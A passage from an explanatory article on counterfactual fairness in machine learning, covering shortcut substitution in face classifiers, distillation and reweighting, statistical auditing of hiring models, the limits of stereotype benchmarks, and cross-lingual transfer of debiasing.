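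A second panel of five found that the editor had changed the person's sex correctly in 96.5 percent of the CelebA-CF pairs and 98.6 percent of the LFW-CF pairs. Hair color and smiles stayed the same in about 96 and 94 percent of pairs. But in CelebA, the filter rejected 80 percent of the edits that started from a man and 57 percent of those that started from a woman, so about two-thirds of the original images in the remaining pairs show women.

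The first measure is pair disagreement, the percentage of pairs in which the model predicts different labels for the two faces. The second is the equalized-odds gap, which is the difference between men and women in either true positive rate or false positive rate, whichever is larger. The team calculated this gap, and accuracy, on the collections' ordinary test photographs. Each figure below is an average over four training runs, given as a percentage or, for gaps, in percentage points.

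| Training method | CelebA accuracy | CelebA pair disagreement | CelebA equalized-odds gap | LFW pair disagreement | LFW equalized-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.53 | 10.26 | 47.10 | 18.06 | 7.66 |
| Counterfactual data augmentation | 95.41 | 4.65 | 44.71 | 12.15 | 7.86 |
| Pairing loss | 94.10 | 2.53 | 51.01 | 9.20 | 8.74 |
| Distillation | 93.08 | 4.44 | 13.23 | 7.94 | 1.88 |

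Augmentation cut pair disagreement on CelebA by more than half, and the pairing loss cut it by three-quarters, but neither narrowed the gap between groups much. After ordinary training, the gap had a standard deviation of 5.57 points across runs, so the apparent fall to 44.71 and rise to 51.01 could both be due to chance. Garg and colleagues had found a similar result in text, where their strongest pairing loss widened the true positive gap between identity terms.

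A model can have a 47-point gap and 95 percent accuracy only if its errors are concentrated in a small group. Here that group is almost certainly blond men, who are rare in CelebA. The edited pairs can't reveal this problem if the model misclassifies both a blond man and the woman the editor turns him into.

Jung and colleagues prove a theorem about such cases, in which a feature such as hair length correlates with the protected attribute without depending on it. If the attribute doesn't affect the label, the equalized-odds gap of a counterfactually fair classifier is at most the largest change in its predictions that the feature can produce, averaged over the parts of the picture that bear on the label. A classifier that ignores the feature therefore has no gap. In the opening example, hair length alone can change the prediction from a certain no to a certain yes, so the theorem allows a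 gap of up to 100 points. The actual gap is 80 points if hair length has nothing to do with the label.

### How one shortcut replaces another

To test whether hair length was responsible, the team lengthened or shortened the hair in 160 CelebA photographs. The ordinary model changed its prediction in 15.27 percent of cases, the model with the pairing loss in 20.37 percent, and the distilled model in 10.85 percent. The first two rates differ by only about eight photographs. Some changes may also be reasonable, because a short haircut leaves less hair to judge the color by.

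Jung and colleagues suggest this happens because sex and hair length are both shortcuts, features that are easy to learn and predict the label in the training data but aren't what the label is about. In their explanation, a model that can't use one shortcut relies more on the other. They cite *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021), which trained networks on images in which several cues predicted the label equally well. The networks tended to rely on simple cues such as color, and also on ethnicity in pictures of faces.

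Part of the effect could arise even if the model gave hair length no extra weight. Suppose a classifier gives a blond person 1 point for hair color. It adds 2 points for a woman and subtracts 2 for a man, then adds 2 for long hair and subtracts 2 for short hair. It predicts "blond" if the total is above zero.

| Blond person | Total with sex | Total without sex |
|---|---|---|
| Long-haired woman | 5 | 3 |
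| Short-haired woman | 1 | −1 |
| Long-haired man | 1 | 3 |
| Short-haired man | −3 | −1 |

When the classifier uses sex, changing a person's sex changes the prediction for everyone with short hair. If women and men have long hair at the rates in the opening example, and there are equally many of each, half of all blond people have short hair. The classifier recognizes all of the blond women and 10 percent of the blond men, a gap of 90 percentage points. Removing sex brings pair disagreement to zero, but the classifier then recognizes 90 percent of the women and 10 percent of the men, a gap of 80 percentage points. Hair length now decides the prediction for everyone, although it is worth the same number of points in the classifier's score as before.

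*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) proves that teaching a simple linear model to ignore one more shortcut never lowers the accuracy of the worst-off group, but can lower the accuracy of another group that the shortcut helped. In the table, for example, short-haired blond women lose the two points that had outweighed their short hair.

The same thing happened with real photographs. Alavi trained networks to classify birds in pictures where the background and a watermark usually matched the type of bird. Training on copies with altered backgrounds lowered accuracy from 97.3 to 93.5 percent on pictures where only the watermark was misleading. Accuracy in the worst group still rose from 66.5 to 93.4 percent, and it reached 98.2 percent when the copies varied both features.

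### How distillation helps, and what else does

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. Jung and colleagues use an ordinary model as the teacher. For each pair of photographs $x$ and $x'$, they average its internal outputs $g$,

$$t = \tfrac12\,[\,g(x) + g(x')\,]$$

and train the student to produce $t$ for both. The training objective also includes the ordinary loss and a pairing loss. Averaging cancels much of the teacher's reliance on sex. The teacher had an easy shortcut in sex and so relied less on hair length, and the student now has a target that holds it to that lower reliance. With the pairing loss alone, the student is free to find a substitute.

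Distillation would change nothing in the points example, because the average for a short-haired blond person is $(1-3)/2 = -1$, the same total as when the classifier ignores sex. The large gain from distillation therefore suggests that the pairing loss makes real networks give hair length more weight. Two other results support this. When the team used a model trained with the pairing loss as the teacher, the CelebA gap was 34.49 instead of 13.23. In another experiment, they added two kinds of distortion to small pictures, one standing in for sex and the other for hair length. Changing the second distortion altered 21 percent of an ordinary model's predictions and 41 percent of those of a model trained with the pairing loss.

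Distillation raised the error rate on CelebA by about half, from about 4.5 to 6.9 percent. Reweighting, which makes rare combinations such as blond men count for more in training, raised it much less. Together with the pairing loss, reweighting gave an accuracy of 95.19 percent, pair disagreement of 4.67 percent and a gap of 25.56 points. On LFW the two together helped little, reducing pair disagreement only to 15.24 percent and the gap to 6.16 points. Developers should try reweighting with the pairing loss first, since it needs no teacher model, and turn to distillation if the gap remains too large.

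Another option is to make further copies that vary hair length, but the edits have to be accurate. In Alavi's bird experiment, when the copies were meant to vary only the background, showing the wrong bird in 5 percent of them cut worst-group accuracy from 93.4 to 63.4 percent. With automatically generated edits on CelebA, the method did no better than ordinary training. Removing shortcuts from a trained model can also go wrong when the model's internal representations of them overlap. In *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026), a method given the names of both shortcuts in a set of car pictures reached 17.7 percent worst-group accuracy, compared with 38.7 percent for the same type of classifier without the method.

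Both remedies are easier to target if the developer knows which feature is the substitute. Jung and colleagues suggest training a simple classifier for each candidate feature on the internal outputs of the model trained with the pairing loss. A feature may be the substitute if its classifier detects it well and it correlates strongly with the protected attribute. Hats, bangs and hair length met both conditions on CelebA. Pale skin also correlated with sex, but its classifier could barely detect it.

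### Which kind of fairness to put first

The developer should first check whether equal treatment of pairs really conflicts with equal results across groups. If the remaining gap comes from a feature that is irrelevant to the task, such as hair length when predicting hair color, the developer should reduce the model's reliance on it, and both kinds of fairness can improve. If the feature is a resolving variable, such as a lifting test for a warehouse job, a difference in selection rates may be acceptable, and the developer should compare error rates instead.

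Equal treatment of pairs can still conflict with equal results across groups. Suppose a bank's model treats both members of every pair alike but approves 40 percent of one group and 30 percent of another. The bank could equalize the rates by lowering the cutoff for the second group, but then an applicant just below the old cutoff would be approved in the second group and refused in the first. Benítez-Peña and colleagues point out that any such correction to a finished model's predictions has to depend on the attribute that defines the groups.

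The argument for putting equal treatment of pairs first is that a decision about a person shouldn't depend on their race or sex, even if results are equal across groups. US courts often reason this way. Anthis and Veitch cite *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), in which the Supreme Court held that a racial disparity in death sentences was insufficient without evidence that race had played a part in the decision.

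The case for putting groups first is that comparing pairs shows only the effect of what the editor changed, whereas group error rates are measured on real people and need no causal model. Benítez-Peña and colleagues add that treating similar people alike can preserve an existing inequality if the features used to judge similarity reflect it. Equal treatment within a pair also doesn't help a blond man whom the classifier fails to identify as blond, if it would have made the same error had he been a woman.

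For loans, jobs and other decisions that give or deny people an opportunity, I would set a limit on disagreement within pairs and then choose the model with the smallest group gap among those that meet it. This resembles the search for a "less discriminatory alternative", which Benítez-Peña and colleagues describe as preferring the least disparate impact among equally effective algorithms. For diagnosis, speech recognition and similar tasks, the main harm is an error and the labels are often reliable, so the limit should be on each group's error rates, with pair disagreement used to choose among the models that meet it. Error rates are a poor limit where the labels are biased, as arrest records may be.

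An institution can also pursue the two aims at different stages. Silva distinguishes predictions from decisions, and gives the example of a university that predicts applicants' success with a counterfactually fair model and then reserves a minimum number of places for students from a particular background. People can see and contest such a rule more easily than an adjustment inside the model, though the law limits which characteristics the rule may use. Neither stage determines who should bear the cost when prejudice makes a borrower's business fail, but Silva suggests that public funds or tax incentives for banks could cover part of it.

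## Testing the finished model

A developer who has set limits for pairs and groups still has to check whether the trained model meets them. Results on the training pairs are poor evidence, because the model may have learned only patterns specific to the program that wrote them. A sensible test plan has five steps, each with a limit the developer writes down before seeing any results.

1. Make new pairs by a different method. If a language model wrote the training pairs, people can write the test pairs by hand or fill in templates.
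2. Use names and terms that never appeared in the training pairs, since Garg and colleagues found that the benefits hardly carried over to such terms. Include some rare names, because a model may respond to an unfamiliar name whatever group it suggests.
3. Measure each group's error rates on real, unaltered data. If a model misses 10 percent of 200 qualified applicants from a group, the margin of error is about 4 points, so a small group may need more data before anyone can judge a two-point gap.
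4. Measure overall accuracy and compare it with the untreated model's. A model that gives everyone the same score treats every pair alike.
5. Send the same input several times, to learn how often a decision changes by chance.

The repeats are cheap and help show how many pairs the other tests will need, so it makes sense to run them early.

### Thirty changed decisions in 1,000 pairs

Suppose an auditor gives a model 1,000 pairs of job applications, each with a man's and a woman's version of the same application, and the model accepts one version and rejects the other in 30 pairs. The auditor then submits one version of each application twice, and the two decisions differ for 28 of them. The 30 differences alone are therefore not evidence of sex bias, because the model's decisions vary about as often when the application stays the same.

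The direction of the changes can still reveal bias. Suppose the model accepted the man and rejected the woman in 26 of the 30 pairs, and did the opposite in 4. If sex made no difference, random variation would favour each about equally often, as in 30 tosses of a coin. The sign test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven, in either direction:

$$p = \frac{2}{2^{n}}\sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}$$

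Here $n$ is the number of pairs with different decisions, and $k$ is the number on the larger side of the split. For a split of 26 to 4, $p$ is 0.00006, or about 1 in 17,000. For 16 to 14 it is 0.86, so chance alone would usually produce a split at least that uneven. With 30 such pairs, the split must be at least 21 to 9 for $p$ to fall below the usual threshold of 0.05.

The test leaves out the 970 pairs with matching decisions, but the size of the effect depends on them. With a split of 26 to 4, women receive a net 22 fewer acceptances per 1,000, a difference of 2.2 percentage points with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 1.1 to 3.3. A split of 16 to 14 gives a difference of 0.2 points, with an interval of −0.9 to 1.3. If the auditor had set a limit of 2 points beforehand, the second result would be good evidence that the average effect is within it. With only 100 pairs, the interval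 would be about three times as wide, too wide to show this.

If the model always gives the same answer to the same application, even a split of 16 to 14 needs further checking, because all 30 changes come from the edits. The near-even split may hide a preference for men in one occupation and for women in another. The auditor should also replace some names with others of the same sex. If that changes 30 decisions too, the model is sensitive to any change of name.

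The sign test also treats each pair as separate evidence. If 20 of the 26 changes against women came from a single template, one badly worded sentence might explain most of the result.

### A hiring audit from November 2026

In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) measured how much four models vary from run to run before testing them for bias. JEV and Laya are decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol are language models from OpenAI. Each model scored 572 CVs from 0 to 100 against a job description for the candidate's occupation. The five highest-scoring CVs for each of the 11 jobs made the shortlist.

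The team scored the unchanged CVs seven times. Then they added one line to the top of each CV, either a label such as "Gender: Female" or a name, and rescored that CV while keeping the other candidates' scores the same. To check accuracy, they used 1,759 other pairs of CVs and jobs already labelled for suitability.

| Model | Standard deviation of a CV's score between runs (points) | Shortlist lost in an ordinary rerun (%) | Shortlist lost after adding a label or name (%) | AUC for suitability |
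|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laya | 0.00 | 0.0 | 11.8 to 23.5 | 0.520 |
| JEV | 0.50 | 2.9 | 0.0 to 8.2 | 0.632 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.43 | 18.3 | 3.7 to 14.8 | 0.636 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4.11 | 29.6 | 24.5 to 50.0 | 0.647 |

GPT-6 Luna's decision on whether a candidate was suitable differed from its usual decision in 5.6 percent of cases. Thirty changed decisions in 1,000 pairs would therefore be unremarkable for this model but unusual for JEV, whose decisions differed in 0.7 percent of cases.

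JEV's biases were small but statistically significant. The largest was 0.37 points in favour of candidates labelled as African over those labelled as North American. Women's names scored 0.16 points higher than men's. Asian names scored 0.11 points lower than white names, but the label "Asian" made no detectable difference compared with "White", so an audit that used only labels would have missed the bias against Asian names. The worst cases were men's names and white names, where 8.2 percent of the shortlist dropped out. That is about three more candidates across all 11 shortlists than in an ordinary rerun.

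Neither OpenAI model showed a significant effect on scores or ranks, but this doesn't mean they are fairer than JEV. With an explicit label, GPT-6 Luna scored women 0.33 points higher than men, nearly three times JEV's difference of 0.12. Only JEV's difference was significant, because GPT-6 Luna's scores varied about eight times as much between runs. GPT-6.1 Sol's shortlists changed no more after the added line than in ordinary reruns.

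Laya gave the same CV the same score every time, but adding almost any line to a CV moved the candidate down one or two places. "Gender: Male" lowered candidates by 1.26 places on average and "Gender: Female" by 1.15. An auditor who compared only the female version with the original CV would have found a penalty that had little to do with being female. Laya's consistency was of no use to an employer, because the model distinguished suitable candidates from unsuitable ones hardly better than chance.

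The audit used only two names for most groups, and GPT-6 Luna generated them, so the results may be specific to those names. It also used only one job description per occupation. Testing more names and jobs would be affordable, since the study's calls cost $23.23 in total for GPT-6 Luna and $290.87 for GPT-6.1 Sol.

### A comparison on real applicants

A year earlier, *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) compared nine language models with Match Score, a dedicated hiring model from the researchers' employer, Eightfold. The comparison used about 10,000 real pairs of candidates and jobs. Software removed names and contact details from the résumés. The candidates had reported their own race or gender. A candidate counted as successful if they reached a stage such as an on-site interview or a job offer.

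The team counted a candidate as selected if the score was at or above the model's median, and calculated the impact ratio:

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{lowest selection rate of any group}}{\text{highest selection rate of any group}}$$

GPT-4o selected 76.6 percent of Asian candidates and 59.3 percent of Native American candidates, a ratio of 0.774. Under the US "four-fifths rule", a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. Match Score's ratio was 0.957 for race and 0.906 for combinations of race and gender. The best ratios among the language models were 0.809 and 0.773, respectively. Match Score was also more accurate, with an AUC of 0.85 compared with 0.74 to 0.77.

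These results favour the company that produced them, and the comparison was uneven because Match Score had learned from hiring data, while the language models got only a prompt. The ratios are also imprecise. GPT-4o's had a margin of error of 0.071, so its true ratio could be above 0.8, and when many groups are compared, the lowest selection rate tends to be low partly by chance. If recruiters had seen Match Score's ratings when choosing whom to interview, that would also bias the outcomes in its favour. Still, the results are useful evidence that a specialised model can be more accurate than a general one without having less equal selection rates.

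Ul Haq and colleagues changed the group signal in a CV and kept the rest the same, whereas Anzenberg and colleagues removed the names and compared real people, whose experience, education and wording differed. A model can ignore names and still select groups at different rates, as the hair-length example showed for photographs. The impact ratio doesn't show whether such a difference is an error, so a developer should also compare how often the model rejects successful candidates from each group.

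### Why a stereotype score may say little about use

Developers often skip tests like these and instead report a score on StereoSet or CrowS-Pairs, two public collections of stereotypes. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2025) quotes a StereoSet item in which the model fills the gap in "Girls tend to be more ____ than boys" with "soft", "determined" or "fish". CrowS-Pairs has 1,508 pairs of sentences, one more stereotyped than the other, and the tester measures which sentence the model assigns a higher probability. On both tests, a score of 50 percent means the model shows no preference for the stereotyped option.

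*Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett et al., 2021) found that benchmarks of this kind confuse race, culture and nationality, and contain errors of logic and grammar. If one sentence in a pair is ungrammatical, a model may assign a higher probability to the other for that reason alone. A score of 50 is also ambiguous, because a model guessing at random would get it too.

The score may also fail to predict how biased the model is in use. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested an older measure called WEAT, which compares how close groups of words lie in an embedding, for example whether male words are closer to career words than female words are. They made embeddings more and less biased, trained hundreds of models on them for coreference and hate-speech detection, and compared WEAT with the models' performance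 gaps. In most conditions, they found no correlation or a negative one.

Part of the mismatch came from the choice of words in the WEAT lists. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with word lists taken from each task's test data. The correlation was then moderate to high for coreference, but still slight or absent for hate speech. Even when the WEAT score was zero, the coreference model's F1 differed by about 0.1 between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences.

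*Choose Your Lenses* (2022) reports a similar result for a newer internal measure. The measure correlated strongly with bias in a task when both used the same dataset, but explained only 2.5 percent of the variation in that bias when the team calculated it on a different dataset. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) compared five language models and found that CrowS-Pairs correlated less strongly with bias in classifying biographies than some other measures did.

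Lum and colleagues asked whether a short test predicts what chatbots write at length. Their short test, from a public suite called BIG-bench, measures whether a male or a female word is likelier to follow a phrase such as "accountant is". They compared it with bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary users and exercises for English learners, all about the same 40 occupations. Two of their measures were

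$$\text{neutrality} = \frac{1}{O}\sum_{o}\lvert m_o - f_o\rvert \qquad \text{skew} = \frac{1}{O}\sum_{o}(m_o - f_o)$$

where $O$ is the number of occupations, and $m_o$ and $f_o$ are the shares of male and female results for occupation $o$. If a model made every engineer a man and every nurse a woman, with equally many occupations of each kind, its skew would be 0 but its neutrality score would be 1, the worst possible. The third measure counted how often the gender matched the stereotype.

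Across seven models, the rank correlations between the short test and the longer texts ranged from −0.39 to 0.57, with an average of 0.12. The longer tests were also weakly correlated with each other, with averages of 0.04 to 0.18. Seven models are too few for precise correlations, and the BIG-bench task differs from StereoSet. But the short test and the stories covered the same occupations and stereotype, which should have made it easy to predict the results of one from the other.

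Newer models also make associations that they don't act on. Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, had eight models guess what kind of university or school a person with a given Chilean surname had attended. Gemini 3.6 Flash linked upper-class surnames to high-status institutions more strongly than it did common surnames, by 62 points out of 100. The models then scored applications for jobs, fellowships, university places and legal aid that were identical except for the surname.

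For five of the eight models, including Gemini 3.6 Flash, the difference in scores was demonstrably smaller than 0.1 standard deviations, the limit set in advance. The correlation between association and decisions was 0.20, but this is very uncertain with only eight models. Qwen 3.7 Max scored applications 2.7 to 5.8 points lower when they included any type of surname than when they had none. As with Laya, an auditor has to compare one name with another to avoid mistaking this for bias against a group.

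A stereotype benchmark can still be a quick way to notice that training has changed something. It should not decide which model to release.

### Counterfactual augmentation and its rivals

Many comparisons of debiasing methods rely on these benchmarks. Meade and colleagues' *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* (2021) compared counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) with four other methods and found that debiasing tended to make language models worse at modeling language. A bias score closer to 50 may therefore not mean that a model is fairer.

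The models in that survey are now old, and newer comparisons have other weaknesses. Parihar and colleagues compared their context-rich version of CDA with plain CDA and several other methods, including some that remove gender from a model's internal representations. They tested all five models on stereotype benchmarks, but only BERT and GPT-2 on practical tasks. The largest model had about a billion parameters.

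The method a comparison calls CDA may also differ from ordinary CDA. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) trains its CDA baseline on StereoSet's anti-stereotyped sentences instead of swapped copies, so a poor result for that baseline would be weak evidence against ordinary CDA. Another of the paper's baselines, CAFIE, doesn't retrain the model. It swaps the identity words in the text so far, computes the probabilities of the next word for both versions, and brings the two sets of probabilities closer together. This requires running the model on an extra version of the text.

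*BiasFreeBench* (2025) compares methods by the answers that chatbots write. Its training methods include fine-tuning on unbiased answers, direct preference optimization and task vectors. For a task vector, the developer deliberately trains a biased copy of the model and then moves the original the opposite way:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - (\theta_{\text{biased}} - \theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's internal numbers. The method needs biased examples but no pairs. It also subtracts anything else the biased copy learned, such as a writing style.

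None of these studies gives a ranking of methods that a developer can safely apply to another task. A fair comparison would start each method from the same model, tune each a similar amount, repeat the training several times, and evaluate every result using the five steps above.

### Whether English pairs help in other languages

In *Bias Beyond English*, Zhou and Lu (2025) trained a multilingual model, XLM-RoBERTa, on English Wikipedia articles with words for gender, race and religion swapped. They tested it on CrowS-Pairs sentences in five languages. Their score measures how much the probability of a sentence's other words changes when a stereotyped word is replaced, so 0 means no change.

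They also tried dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and SentenceDebias. SentenceDebias uses the swapped examples to find a direction $v$, of length 1, that represents bias in the model's internal representations. It then removes that direction from each representation $h$:

$$h' = h - (v^{T}h)\,v$$

| Language | Fall in score with CDA (%) | With dropout (%) | With SentenceDebias (%) |
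|---|---|---|---|
| English | 12.7 | 9.6 | 22.4 |
| Chinese | 5.3 | 2.7 | 38.0 |
| Russian | 6.3 | 5.0 | 23.9 |
| Thai | 3.9 | 4.6 | 34.3 |
| Indonesian | 5.1 | 5.1 | 22.9 |

English pairs therefore also helped in other languages, but CDA lost half or more of its effect. The Thai score fell only from 63.4 to about 61, still far above the untreated English score of 37.1. SentenceDebias transferred much better, perhaps because the model represents gender or race in similar directions in different languages.

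These figures call for caution. Zhou and Lu translated the sentences with Google Translate, so the Thai test measures American stereotypes in Thai. Low scores can also reflect poor comprehension rather than low bias. Another model, Qwen 2.5, scored 13.0 in Thai, which it doesn't officially support, and 26.4 in Chinese, where it is strong. Zhou and Lu attribute the low Thai score to unintelligible or generic output.

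English pairs also lack features that matter in other languages, such as the gender endings of Russian past-tense verbs. An English word list is unlikely to cover caste in India or the class associations of a Chilean surname. A developer who releases a model in several languages should have speakers of each language write test pairs and set separate limits for each one.

### Warning signs

| Warning sign | What it suggests | What to check next |
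|---|---|---|
| The gap is small on pairs from the training editor but large on handwritten ones | The model learned the editor's habits | Retrain with pairs from several sources, then test on another new set |
| The gap returns with new names | The model learned the listed names, not the general rule | A longer and more varied list, including rare names |
| Unchanged inputs give as many changed decisions as the pairs do | Random variation | The direction of the changes, with a sign test on more pairs |
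| Swapping names within one group changes as many decisions | Sensitivity to any edit | Differences between groups, with the same kind of edit in every version |
| Names affect decisions but explicit labels don't | The names may signal class, age or nationality | Several names per group, matched for how common they are |
| The counterfactual gap shrinks but one group's errors rise | A pairing loss that is too strong, or a substitute shortcut | A smaller weight, and features that correlate with the group |
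| Nearly everyone gets the same score | The model has stopped telling people apart | Accuracy overall and within each group |
| A stereotype benchmark improves but decisions don't | The benchmark measures something else | Pairs from the task that the model will perform |
| English results are good and another language's are poor | The training did not carry over | Pairs by native speakers, and comprehension in that language |
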